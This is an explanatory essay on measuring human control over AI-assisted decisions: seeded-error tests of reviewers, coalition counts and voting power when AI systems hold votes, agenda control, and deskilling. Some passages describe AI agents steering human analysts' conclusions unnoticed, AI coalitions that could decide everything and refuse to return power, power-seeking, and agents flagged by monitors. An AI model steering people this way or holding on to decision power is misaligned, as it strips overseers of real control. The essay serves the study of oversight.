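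Green is more pessimistic after surveying 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies on government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by machine, 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". Green argues that the evidence supports none of these approaches. For example, police in London judged facial-recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they were. Studies have also found that automation bias persists after people are trained and told to verify the machine's output, and that explanations can make people trust wrong recommendations more. Green also argues that these policies shift blame from the managers who chose a system to the staff who operate it. Passi and Singh call people in this position "moral crumple zones", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash.

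Green cites the Allegheny study as an exception. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), a review of experiments, suggests why the results differ. It counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers who were paid by the task and had no stake in the questions, such as whether a stranger would commit another crime. All four studies without automation bias used experts doing work that matched their jobs, and the three studies that found bias among such experts found much less of it. Thirteen studies are too few to settle the matter, but they suggest that online workers and experienced caseworkers may miss different shares of errors.

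### Recent experiments on people overseeing AI

The Allegheny tool produced a single number from a family's records. Current AI systems write arguments for their recommendations and increasingly carry out the work themselves, so the Allegheny figures are now mostly of historical interest. Newer experiments still find automation bias, though often at modest rates.

In a pathology experiment, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images before and after seeing an AI system's advice. In 67 of 560 assessments, the experts moved their estimate across a 25% threshold to agree with the AI. This corrected a mistake in 29 cases and overturned a correct judgment in the other 38, or about 7% of all assessments. Time pressure didn't make experts abandon correct judgments more often, but it appeared to make the resulting errors larger. The 7%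 can't be used to calculate how often experts catch the AI's errors, because the 560 assessments include some in which the AI was right.

Another experiment, reported in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), compared cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with the general public. Incorrect advice misled the public in 9.0% of cases and the cadets in 3.9%, but the cadets were no better at accepting correct advice. A catch rate alone would not have shown this, which is one reason to measure false overrides as well.

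The design of a review form may affect how many errors get corrected as much as the choice of reviewers does. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's labels. They were less likely to correct a wrong label when correcting it took extra effort, or when they had a favourable view of AI. An office that lets reviewers approve a recommendation with one click but requires a written justification for each override should expect them to correct fewer errors.

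Supervising an AI agent is harder to measure than accepting or rejecting its advice, because the supervisor has to decide what to check. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw agents whose code contained hidden defects. Participants ran tests and inspected the output, but not in ways that would have revealed the defects, and they sometimes misread the evidence they had. Their confidence was about the same on every task, but their success at finding defects varied substantially. An office therefore can't rely on reviewers' reported confidence or on activity logs to show whether they are catching errors.

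These are all experiments, and *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that most research on overseeing AI uses artificial checking tasks. The best evidence about testing reviewers during their normal work comes from airports.

### False bombs in real luggage

Airport screeners look at X-ray images of thousands of bags and almost never see a bomb. People are worse at finding things that rarely appear, so many airports use threat image projection, which inserts a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray of a passenger's bag. If the screener raises the alarm, the system shows that the threat was false, and the screener examines the bag again without it. The system also records when a screener misses the threat.

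Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed four years of results from one European airport, covering 1.2 million false threats and 728 screeners. The airport aimed to insert a false threat into 2.9% of bags. Screeners caught a little under 90% of these threats in the early years and a higher share towards the end.

The airport also sent people through security with real prohibited items. In 1,184 of these covert tests, screeners found 79% of the items. A screener who finds 90% of the false images therefore won't necessarily find 90% of real weapons. Still, screeners who scored higher on the false images also did better in the covert tests. Their odds of finding the real item were almost 50% higher for each standard deviation increase in score.

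Part of the difference may be that some of the false images look false. A bomb may appear to pass through the heel of a shoe, or lie at an odd angle to everything else in the tray. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) showed 600 false images to 83 professional screeners. About one image in six had an item at an unnatural angle, and screeners found these threats more easily. But the effect on the airport's overall figures was small. Riz à Porta and colleagues estimate that if no items had been at odd angles, screeners there would have missed 12.8% of false threats instead of 11.7%.

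The rising scores also made it harder to distinguish stronger screeners from weaker ones. In the first six months, Buser and colleagues needed 93 false threats per screener to do this with a reliability of 0.7, which means that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between people. By the last six months they needed 189, because so many screeners scored close to the maximum. The data can't show whether the screeners had improved or had come to recognise the images. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing the easiest images when the average score approaches 90%.

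### Running the test in an office

An office can adapt this method to decisions about people. One example is the benefits office from the previous section, whose staff review 6,000 proposed refusals a month.

The office first chooses which kind of error reviewers should catch and by what point. The choice needs to be specific enough to test, such as "refusals caused by counting the same income twice, caught before the letter goes out" rather than "wrong decisions."

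It then needs cases with known answers. Experienced staff take closed files that the reviewers haven't seen, decide them independently of the software, and keep those on which they agree. They change the identifying details and introduce the chosen error into some files, so that the software recommends refusing people who qualify. The other files keep a correct recommendation. Gan and Gan (2026) stress in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* that a test needs these clean cases, because without them a reviewer who rejected every recommendation would get a perfect score. The airport data lack this check. The system recorded how many ordinary bags screeners rejected, but many of those bags contained a forbidden bottle of liquid, so rejecting them wasn't a false alarm.

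The prepared files go into the normal queue, in the normal format, with a marker that reviewers can't see. The marker stops the system from sending a letter or making a payment, whatever the reviewer decides. If the office adds 180 files with seeded errors each month (equal to 3% of the ordinary refusals) and 180 clean files, reviewers who take four and a half minutes per case will need 27 extra hours in total. If real errors are much rarer than 3%, the seeded ones will probably make reviewers more alert than usual, which would make the measured catch rate too high.

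The number of seeded errors limits what the office can conclude. If reviewers catch half of the 180 seeded errors, the margin of error is about seven percentage points. If three reviewers share the work equally, each sees 60, and the margin for one person is about 13 points. One month's test can therefore indicate whether the office has a problem, but not which reviewer should get more training. Buser and colleagues recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 before a score has consequences for an individual. At the airport they studied, reaching that level took an average of 214 false threats per screener.

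Catch rates also depend on how suspicious reviewers are. Gan and Gan separate suspicion from skill with a standard measure from signal detection theory:

$$d' = z(\text{catch rate}) - z(\text{false-override rate})$$

Here $z$ converts a percentage into its position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 5% becomes −1.645. A reviewer who catches half of the errors and wrongly overrides 5% of correct recommendations has a $d'$ of 1.645. If the same reviewer became more suspicious and wrongly overrode 20%, they could catch 79% of the errors with the same $d'$. In the example of the two models, $d'$ rises from about 1.3 to 3.1, so the reviewers became better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones, not just more suspicious. With 100 seeded errors and 100 clean cases, Gan and Gan put the standard error of $d'$ at about 0.25, which is small enough to detect a difference that large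 but not a small decline from one month to the next.

$d'$ can rise without the reviewers becoming more skilled, since the better model may make errors that are easier to spot. The model may also fix the easy errors and leave the hard ones, which would lower the catch rate even if the reviewers worked exactly as before. Repeating the test with seeded errors of the same difficulty helps separate changes in the reviewers from changes in the model.

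The method can also measure automation bias when software helps people find errors. In an example by Gan and Gan, people working alone catch 50% of errors and people who make full use of an automated checker catch 91%, both with a 5% false alarm rate. By the same formula, the checker alone would catch about 80%. If people with the checker also catch only 80%, they probably either defer to it or have little information to add to its results.

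The office should tell reviewers that it tests them, since they will eventually find out, but not which cases are seeded. The airport screeners also knew they were being tested. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) warn in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* that such tests probably overstate real detection, because people behave differently when they suspect a test. Continuous testing reduces this problem by giving reviewers a reason to stay alert on every case. But the catch rate is measured while reviewers are being tested, so it may stop being accurate soon after the testing ends. The office can also decide a random sample of finished cases again and compare the errors it finds with the seeded catch rate, much as the airport could compare its scores with covert tests.

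American regulators already require something similar of clinical laboratories, which must test samples whose correct results are withheld from them alongside real patients' samples. AI companies have let outsiders test their automated monitors with planted failures. Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation that ran some of these tests, found no published equivalent for the people who review what the monitors flag.

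### What happens after someone notices an error

*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, an online forum post, proposes planting errors to identify reviewers who approve everything. A commenter objects that such tests mostly cover the failures their designers expect. The tests may also miss organisations that respond too slowly and reviewers who recognise an error but don't act on it, perhaps because they fear legal liability.

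The first part of the objection is right, as Gan and Gan concede. Seeded errors only measure whether reviewers catch the kinds of error that someone seeded. The office can reduce the problem by basing new test cases on errors found in appeals and random checks, and by asking people who didn't design the software to invent others, but neither method will produce a fault that nobody has thought of. A 90% catch rate on double-counted income is weak evidence that reviewers would notice if the software started to misread foreign pension documents.

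The office can deal with the rest of the objection by tracking each seeded error after a reviewer notices it. Suppose reviewers recognise 70 of 100 seeded errors but report only 50, supervisors accept 40 of the reports, and the office corrects 30 of the errors before the letters would have gone out. The catch rate is 70% if the test counts the errors reviewers recognised, and 30% if it counts the decisions corrected in time. The 30% is the better measure of control because it treats as failures the 20 errors that reviewers recognised but didn't report, the ten that supervisors dismissed and the ten that the office fixed too late. Measured this way, the Australian assessors' catch rate for home-support funding would be zero, however many wrong classifications they recognised, because the rules don't let anyone change the result.

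To find the errors that reviewers recognise but don't report, the office needs to know what they thought. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends having reviewers record their own judgment before they see the machine's recommendation. If a reviewer first decides to approve an application and then signs the software's refusal, either the software changed the reviewer's mind or disagreeing was too much trouble. A confidential interview about a few such cases could help distinguish the two. According to experiments that Green cites, deciding first can also improve the review, although it takes longer and removes some of the savings that led the office to buy the software.

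Pistillo and colleagues also propose measuring the delay. Their "time-to-review-and-patch" is the sum of the time from an AI agent's action to an automated flag, from the flag to human review, and from the review to a fix. In an incident that OpenAI disclosed, a monitoring system flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the company took another two and a half hours to stop the run. A test that ended at the flag or the start of the review would have missed most of the delay.

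Delays can also grow when many cases arrive at once. Anthropic's staff manually review about 50 records of agent activity a week. Pistillo and colleagues note that if an incident produced 5,000 correct flags, clearing them at that rate would take years, though staff could presumably work faster in an emergency. An office can test whether its reviewers keep up by seeding errors during its busiest week and checking whether they still correct them before the decisions take effect.

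## Measuring who can determine an outcome

A catch rate only makes sense when there is a right answer. When a hospital board picks one of two sensible staffing plans, there is no error to catch, but it still matters whether the board or its planning software determined the choice. For decisions like this, a measure should identify who could have got a different result if they had wanted one.

In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (2026), Moon and Boudreaux of RAND, an American policy research organisation, propose a way to count the people who can determine an outcome. Their model is based on social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn individual preferences into joint decisions.

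### Decisive coalitions

A decisive coalition is a group whose agreement is enough to settle a decision, whatever the others want. On a committee of five that decides by majority, any three or more members form a decisive coalition. A minimal coalition is a decisive coalition that would no longer be decisive if any one member left. The committee's minimal coalitions are therefore its groups of exactly three members, and there are ten of these.

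Moon and Boudreaux recommend tracking the distribution of decisive coalitions (which groups can settle which questions), the size of the minimal ones, and their composition (how many of their members are human). They also describe three ways AI can reduce human influence. In human disenfranchisement, fewer people take part in decisions. If a five-member committee shrinks to three because software does most of its work, any two members can settle a question. Two people have lost their say, but every minimal coalition is still entirely human, so the change shows up only in the size and distribution. In AI enfranchisement, AI systems gain decision-making power, which changes the composition. The third is agenda control, or power over which options reach the people who decide.

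In the model's end state, a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. Every decisive coalition contains at least one minimal coalition, so if only one exists, nothing can pass without all of its members, and nobody else's opinion affects the outcome. A company whose sole owner decides everything is already in this state, with a coalition of one human. The end state is a warning about AI only if the coalition includes AI systems.

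In the interview RAND published, Boudreaux gives three reasons why people might not recover from such a state: the AI systems would have to agree to give power back, people might no longer have the skills to use it, and removing AI from so many institutions would be complex and expensive. Only the first follows from the mathematics, because a coalition that decides everything also decides whether to change the voting rules. The other two are predictions about people and costs, which can't be tested by counting coalitions.

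### Giving AI two seats out of five

Suppose the committee of five replaces its members with AI systems one at a time, and each system gets a vote. There are still ten minimal coalitions of three members each, but their composition changes.

| AI members | All human | Mixed | All AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

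The first replacement removes six all-human coalitions and the third removes only one. But the third matters most, because after it the AI systems can decide everything without the people, who need the agreement of at least one AI system to decide anything. Someone who looked only for the largest drop in the number of all-human coalitions would flag the first replacement and miss the third.

With two AI members, people still hold a majority of the seats, but their power depends on whether the AI systems vote together. The Banzhaf index measures a member's voting power by going through every way the other members could vote and counting how often that member's vote would change the result. The normalised version divides each member's count by the sum of all members' counts.

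If all five members vote independently, each can change the result when exactly two of the other four are in favour, which happens in 6 of the 16 ways those four could vote. This count is the same for everyone, so each member has a fifth of the power, and the two AI systems together have two-fifths.

Now suppose the AI systems always vote the same way, so that they act as one member with two votes. The three people can vote in eight ways. The AI pair can't change the result when the people are unanimous, which happens in two of the eight. In the other six, one or two people are in favour, and the pair decides the outcome. A person can change the result only when the others have cast exactly two votes in favour. This happens if the AI pair is in favour and both other people are against, or the other way round, so each person has a count of two. The pair's share of the power is

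$$\frac{6}{6 + 2 + 2 + 2} = \frac{1}{2}$$

The AI systems therefore hold 40% of the seats but 50% of the voting power, and each person's share of that power falls from a fifth to a sixth. The people can overrule the AI systems only if all three agree.

The Shapley value is another way to calculate power. *Dimensions of Power* (2026), a guide to such indices, explains that the Banzhaf index gives every coalition equal weight, whereas the Shapley value gives more weight to coalitions that can form in more orders. The Shapley value also gives the AI pair exactly half. Neither index accounts for people who would never vote together. The Owen value partly does this by restricting which coalitions can form, but somebody has to choose the restrictions.

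The result depends much more on whether AI systems vote as a bloc. Two copies of the same model given the same documents would probably agree most of the time, but models from different companies may not. In *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026), two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, analysed whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. When told to favour results that confirmed this hypothesis, they changed different parts of their analyses, and the correlation between their changes was close to zero (−0.06). The study tested how the agents did research rather than how they voted, and two agents can reach the same verdict by different routes. A committee with AI members could check its own records to see whether pairs of AI systems agreed more often than pairs of people.

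### How an agenda setter wins without a vote

Counting votes can't detect agenda control, because whoever chooses the options doesn't need a vote. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2022) shows how far this power can extend. The paper is about legislatures where a committee chair or party leader proposes policies, but its main example works just as well for a hospital board whose planning software proposes staffing plans.

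Suppose the board has three members and plan Z is in force. The software has no vote. In each of three rounds, it proposes one alternative to the current plan, and the board votes on which of the two to keep. The plan that wins the last vote takes effect. The software and the board members rank the plans as follows.

| | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | W | X | Y | Z |
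| Member 1 | Z | W | X | Y |
| Member 2 | X | Y | Z | W |
| Member 3 | Y | Z | W | X |

The software first proposes Y, which beats Z with the votes of members 2 and 3. It then proposes X, which beats Y with the votes of members 1 and 2. Finally it proposes W, which beats X with the votes of members 1 and 3. The board ends up with W, the outcome the software was steering towards, even though all three members prefer the original plan, Z, to W.

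Ali and colleagues prove that thinking ahead doesn't protect the members if the software can adapt its proposals to each result. In the last round, a board that still has Z will move to Y, one that has Y will move to X, and one that has X will move to W. Members who know this can work backwards. If they reject Y in the first round, they will end up with X, and if they accept it, they will end up with W. Members 1 and 3 prefer W to X, so they vote for Y. The same reasoning leads them to accept X in the second round.

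Throughout, any two of the three board members form a decisive coalition, meaning that together they can determine the outcome. All three minimal coalitions are entirely human, so Moon and Boudreaux's metrics of coalition size and composition would show no loss of human control.

The result requires enough rounds and, for every plan except the agenda setter's favourite, another plan that both the agenda setter and a majority prefer. Ali and colleagues call this second condition manipulability. It is common when a decision has three or more separate dimensions, such as cost, waiting times and staff workload, and when the agenda setter can attach side payments to its proposals. The model also assumes that only one agenda setter can make proposals and that there is a fixed deadline. Earlier work that Ali and colleagues cite found that agenda setters lose much of their power when negotiations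 can go on indefinitely. A board can therefore protect itself by letting members propose their own plans, or by refusing to treat the software's last proposal as final.

Software that prepares options can determine outcomes without planning three votes ahead, and most of it doesn't plan that way. It may leave out some options, which then "are just not there anymore", as Boudreaux puts it, or it may present every option but recommend one.

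*Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a trial published by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin in October 2026, measured how an AI agent's recommendations affected the choices of 50 professional analysts. Each analyst worked with an AI coding agent to analyse data about a policy and recommend what to do with it. Four decisions in the analysis and the final recommendation each had two defensible options, and a coin flip determined which one the agent would favour. The analysts didn't know this. In the four analytical decisions, they chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

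The agent's preference about the final recommendation had a smaller effect, 17 percentage points, which could have been chance (p = 0.069). But the coin flips for the earlier decisions were enough to predict 82% of the analysts' recommendations to roll out or discontinue the policy, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. Herdağdelen and colleagues call this analysis exploratory because they didn't specify it in advance, so it needs repeating. If the result is replicated, an agent may influence a conclusion more through the steps that lead to it than by arguing for it directly.

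The analysts mostly didn't notice the agent's influence. More than half considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. When they justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments and only 15% mentioned the agent. Interviews with decision-makers are therefore a poor way to measure agenda control.

An assistant's small preferences can also add up when several people consult it. Suppose five human committee members each follow its preference 86% of the time, independently. A majority will then side with the assistant about 98% of the time. This figure is only an illustration, because real members discuss their decisions and may know more about them than the analysts did about theirs. But counting seats would not reveal this kind of influence, since all ten minimal winning coalitions are made up of humans.

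People still seem to make the largest choices in the organisations that use AI most. *rTaste* (2026) cites an assessment in which METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found no evidence that any of four leading AI companies relied on agents to set research agendas or make budget decisions. This is reassuring about formal agendas, but it doesn't rule out the kind of influence that Herdağdelen and colleagues measured, where people set the question and the agent's preferences affect how they answer it.

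### Measuring control of the agenda

An institution can begin by measuring the share of options that software removes before anyone sees them and the share of the remaining options that AI wrote. Suppose a research funder receives 400 proposals, its software shortlists 40, and a panel of five people funds ten. The software has removed 90% of the proposals, and the panel has removed another 7.5%.

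Both figures can overstate the loss of human control, as the unreviewed share can. The 360 discarded proposals may all have been ineligible. A manager who asks an AI system for ten plans that would shorten waiting times without closing a clinic has a good deal of control, even though AI wrote every option. People also controlled agendas before software did. If a junior official used to discard 360 proposals after reading the first page of each, the panel may have no less control than before.

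The funder can learn more by auditing a sample of the discarded proposals. It might mix 100 of them with some that the software shortlisted, hide which are which, and ask experienced staff which ones deserve the panel's attention. If the staff choose eight of the 100 discarded proposals, the software probably discarded about 29 good ones in total, though the true number could be from about 15 to 50. The funder should run the same audit on proposals screened by human staff, since they discard good proposals too. It should also check whether the good proposals that the software discards have something in common. If all 29 came from small universities, that would matter more than losing 29 at random, because the software would in effect be setting a policy on who gets funded.

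This kind of audit measures the opinion of the staff, who may not want what the panel wants. A more direct test is to return some discarded proposals to the shortlist, unmarked, and see how often the panel funds them. For example, the funder could add 20 discarded proposals to the 40 shortlisted in each round. If the panel almost never funds the returned proposals, the software is removing proposals the panel would have rejected anyway. If the panel funds them as often as the others, the software has been determining which good proposals get a chance. With only ten grants a round, the funder would need several rounds to tell which is happening.

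Neither test can find an option that nobody wrote down. When an AI system generates the options, as it might for plans and policies, staff could list their own ideas before seeing the AI's list, and the institution could count how many of those ideas the AI's list lacks. Boudreaux has a similar habit of writing down ideas before asking a model anything, out of concern about accepting whatever it offers.

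### Counting reachable outcomes instead of votes

Two measures from computer science avoid the problem by ignoring votes. They ask how much a person's actions can affect what happens next.

The first is empowerment, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in 2005. It is the largest amount of information that an agent's actions can carry into its future:

$$\mathcal{E} = \max_{p(a)} I(A; S')$$

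Here $A$ is the action, $S'$ is the state that follows, and $I$ is the mutual information between them, or how much the result tells us about the action. The maximum is over all probability distributions $p(a)$ the agent could use to choose its actions. If each action always leads to the same result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different results the agent can bring about. An official who can assign any of eight funding levels has an empowerment of 3 bits. If software offers only two of the eight, this falls to 1 bit, and if the official can only sign the software's answer, it is zero. Empowerment therefore detects some of the agenda control that a count of votes misses.

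Empowerment also falls when control is unreliable. Suppose an official can approve or refuse an application, but half the time the system ignores the choice and flips a coin. Empowerment drops from 1 bit to about 0.19 bits, even though the outcome still matches the official's choice 75% of the time.

The other measure is POWER, from *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* by Turner and colleagues, who used it to study why AI systems with many different goals might all try to keep their options open. It is an agent's average ability to achieve a wide range of goals:

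$$\text{POWER}(s) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\, \mathbb{E}_R\left[V^*_R(s) - R(s)\right]$$

Each goal $R$ gives every state a score. $V^*_R(s)$ is the total score an agent would collect by acting perfectly from state $s$, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later scores count. The formula subtracts the current state's score, which the agent can no longer affect, and averages over all the goals. For an official who makes a single lasting choice, POWER is the average score of the best available option. If the scores are random numbers between 0 and 1, this average is $n/(n+1)$ for $n$ options, which is 0.89 for eight funding levels and 0.67 for two.

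Neither measure accounts for whether people know how to use their influence. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* illustrates this weakness with a remote control for the universe. Someone with the remote who doesn't know what the buttons do has enormous influence but can't use it to get what they want. Empowerment counts the results the buttons could produce, and POWER assumes that the person would press the best one.

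The difference can be large. If the official's eight funding levels are on unlabelled buttons, the official can only press one at random and will score 0.5 on average, the same as with no choice.

| What the official can do | Empowerment | POWER | Average score achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose from eight levels | 3 bits | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Choose from two levels | 1 bit | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Sign the software's answer | 0 bits | 0.50 | 0.50 |
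| Press one of eight unlabelled buttons | 3 bits | 0.89 | 0.50 |

Real managers are sometimes close to the last row. They may have authority over dozens of settings in a system without knowing what changing any of them would do. The same forum post suggests measuring whether people can predict how a system will behave. An institution could ask managers how changing a setting would affect, say, the number of refusals, then make the change in a test copy of the system and compare the results with their predictions.

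Another problem is that calculating either measure requires somebody to list the states an institution could be in and estimate how each action would change them. That is feasible for an official with eight buttons, but not for a ministry. POWER also requires somebody to choose which goals to average over. Averaging over every conceivable goal gives weight to many that nobody has, while averaging over people's actual goals requires finding out what they are. Both measures are most useful for a single well-defined task, or as a reminder to count the outcomes people can reach as well as the votes they hold.

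### Applying the coalition count to an agency

Counting coalitions is easier, but it requires a list of members and a rule for combining their votes. Both are in a committee's minutes, but in an agency it may be unclear what counts as a member. Fifty copies of one model could count as 50 members or as one, and the choice changes the result, as the example of the AI pair shows. A supplier that can change the model overnight may also count as a member.

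The rules can also change while the members stay the same. In November 2025, the Australian aged-care assessors and delegates kept their jobs and titles, but a new rule removed them from every coalition that could settle a home-support classification. A count made the previous month would have been out of date once the rule took effect.

An agency can deal with much of this by starting from one kind of decision instead of the whole organisation. For home-support funding, an auditor would ask who can change one person's funding level before it takes effect, who can change it afterwards, and who can change the rule for everyone. Nobody who handles the case can change the level before it takes effect. Departmental reviewers can change it afterwards if the applicant asks, and the minister, the department and Parliament can change the rule. People therefore still form decisive coalitions, but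 these don't include the assessors who handle individual cases. A single count for the department would hide this by combining the minister's power with the assessors' lack of it.

The auditor should check these answers against what happens in practice. A legal power that staff have never used may turn out to need a password only the supplier has. Permission records show who the system allows to change a result, and a rehearsal on a dummy case shows whether those people can do it.

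Moon and Boudreaux recommend that policymakers consider minimum levels of human participation in decisive coalitions for high-stakes areas such as democratic government, the military and critical infrastructure. They suggest that organisations such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology could treat the composition of coalitions as one of the risks they measure. The wording of any such minimum matters. Suppose a benefit payment requires the agreement of both the software and an official. The only minimal coalition for making a payment then includes a human, so the agency would satisfy a rule requiring a human in every minimal coalition. But the official can only block payments that the software approves, and cannot help an applicant it rejects. A stricter rule would require at least one decisive coalition made up only of people. The committee with two AI members would satisfy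 even this rule, though its three people would have to be unanimous to use their power.

They also want institutions to track the composition over time and check whether they could restore human decision-making. Boudreaux would also track override rates, despite their flaws as a measure.

In June 2026, Boudreaux said that the RAND researchers were developing "agency audits", which governments, companies and researchers could use to assess how each new AI model might affect human decision-making. Existing assessments cover dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, but Boudreaux argues that nothing comparable exists for human agency. Coalitions depend on an agency's rules, so an audit of a model can't count them before the agency installs it. The audit could measure properties of the model that would affect the count later: how often copies of it agree with one another, which options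 it tends to leave out, and how strongly its preferences influence the people who work with it. Using 50 analysts and a coin, Herdağdelen and colleagues have already shown how to measure that influence.

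## Measuring whether people can still do the work unaided

Officials with the authority to overrule a system can only use that authority well if they know how to do the work themselves. Deskilling is the loss of an ability through lack of practice after a machine takes over a task. It can reduce practical control even if the rules, job titles and decisive coalitions stay the same.

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains how operators of industrial plants lose the skill to control them manually. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to a human operator, who watches the system and takes over when it fails. The operator therefore gets little practice at controlling the plant, but has to do it when something has gone wrong and the job needs more skill than usual. A former expert may control the plant like a beginner, pushing the process too far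 one way and then too far the other, and may struggle to tell whether the plant is faulty or the last adjustment was a mistake.

Knowledge also fades when people don't use it often, and operators learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. In 1983, former manual operators were monitoring the automated plants. Bainbridge reported a concern that these systems were "riding on their skills", which later generations of operators could not be expected to have.

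Even highly motivated people can't pay effective attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which little happens. Managers sometimes make operators keep a log to hold their attention, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators almost never have to step in. A manager who looked only at the low failure rate would probably cut the training budget.

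### Three measures of unaided skill

An institution can count each person's recent hours of unaided practice, test how well people perform without the AI system, and count how many new staff ever learn the task. Hours of practice are the easiest to record and give the earliest warning, but only the test measures how well people do the work.

Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, gives a useful notation for such a test. Let $K_0$ be a person's unaided performance before they start using AI, and $K_1$ their unaided performance after a period of use. The change in skill is

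$$\Delta K = K_1 - K_0$$

Fan uses $Y$ for what the person produces with the AI's help. An institution's ordinary records contain $Y$, which can rise while skill falls. Suppose a benefits officer working alone decides 85% of cases correctly. With new software the officer gets 95% right, but after two years of using it would get only 75% right without it. The office's records show a gain of ten percentage points, even though the officer's unaided accuracy has fallen by ten.

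The gap between aided and unaided performance, 20 points in this example, is how far the office's performance would drop if the software failed tomorrow. It doesn't measure deskilling, because the gap also widens when the software improves and the officer's skill stays the same. Measuring deskilling requires a baseline from before the software arrived, which few offices think to collect.

New staff have no skill to lose, so the office has to compare recruits who trained with AI against recruits who trained without it, or against a fixed standard. Hiring figures are a weak substitute. Fan cites early studies that found that junior hiring fell at firms that adopt AI. Fewer juniors means fewer people who could learn the task, but the figures don't measure what the remaining juniors learn.

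### Airline pilots without their automation

Aviation has studied this problem for longer than most fields. Casner, Geven and colleagues put 16 working airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator and removed different parts of the automation (*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, 2014). The pilots averaged 17,844 flying hours, including 623 in the previous year.

To test manual flying, the researchers had the pilots fly an arrival three ways: on autopilot, by hand with a flight director (a display that shows which control movements to make), and by hand with only the basic instruments. The table gives the share of assigned courses, speeds and altitudes the pilots missed.

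| Error during arrival | Autopilot | By hand, with flight director | By hand, instruments only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off course | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| Speed wrong by more than 10 knots | 8% | 23% | 15% |
| Altitude wrong by more than 300 feet | 2% | 10% | 10% |

Pilots made more errors when flying by hand, but Casner and colleagues found no statistically significant association between errors and the level of automation. Each cell covers only 48 assignments. They suspected that some of the errors came from the autothrottle, which controls engine power, or from the pilots' understanding of it. Pilots flying by hand rarely made errors on the final approach.

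Pilots struggled more in the missed approach, when they abandon a landing and climb away. They missed 38% of assigned speeds in one hand-flown condition and 6% in the other, though the paper's text and table are inconsistent about which was which. Casner and colleagues judged the pilots' hand control rusty but largely intact, even though only two of the 16 said they ever practised with all the aids off.

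Pilots did worse at the mental tasks that automation normally handles. Without the flight management computer, which follows a programmed route, they had to navigate by radio beacons. All 16 had learned this in training, but none still practised it. Fifteen could tune the beacon and 15 could fly to it. But seven misjudged the point at which to abandon the landing, six then flew the wrong heading, and three descended below the minimum altitude. Four failed to make a descent they had just read aloud from the chart. Only one pilot completed the exercise without an error. The pilots still knew how to work the equipment, but lost track of where they were and what came next.

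The researchers also secretly turned off the system that warns of instrument failures, then introduced three faults. Almost every pilot noticed each time that something was wrong. Thirteen of the 16 pilots diagnosed a faulty altimeter, but 12 strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude. Only nine diagnosed a faulty heading indicator, although a working one was available elsewhere in the cockpit. When all the airspeed readings became false, 15 pilots slowed until the stall warning went off. Half of the group resolved the problem after no more than two warnings, and the others had between four and 13.

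Pilots who said they practised puzzling instrument readings in their regular training did no better. Casner and colleagues suggest that this training may cover only a few familiar failures. Bainbridge had earlier argued that nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so training has to teach general strategies for working out what is wrong.

Attention may explain part of the result. About every two minutes, the researchers asked the pilots what they were thinking about. The pilots were thinking about something other than the flight 20% of the time with the flight management computer and 5% of the time without it. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and triggered more stall warnings (0.76). Correlations among 16 people can't show whether following along with the automation maintains these skills or inattentive pilots simply do worse at everything.

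A larger limitation is that the study measured $K_1$ without $K_0$. Nobody had tested these pilots before they spent most of their careers with automation, so some may never have been good at diagnosing false readings. The researchers had also told the co-pilot not to offer advice, so a real crew would presumably catch more of the errors.

### Recent practice and total experience

Also in 2014, *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots* (Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues) compared two groups of pilots who differ greatly in how often they practise. The 27 long-haul captains averaged about 15,000 flying hours but only 3.4 landings in the past 30 days. The 30 short-haul first officers averaged about 3,400 hours and 16.6 landings in the same period. The airline picked almost all of the pilots at random and scheduled the test as part of their work, so the sample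 is less likely to over-represent confident pilots than Casner's, which was made up of volunteers.

Near the end of a simulated flight to Munich, the autopilot failed and the pilots had to land by hand without a flight director. Seven captains (26%) and two first officers (7%) strayed further from the correct path than licensing tests allow. With groups this small, that difference could be chance. But a combined measure of deviation throughout the approach was more than twice as high for the captains as for the first officers, which is very unlikely to be chance.

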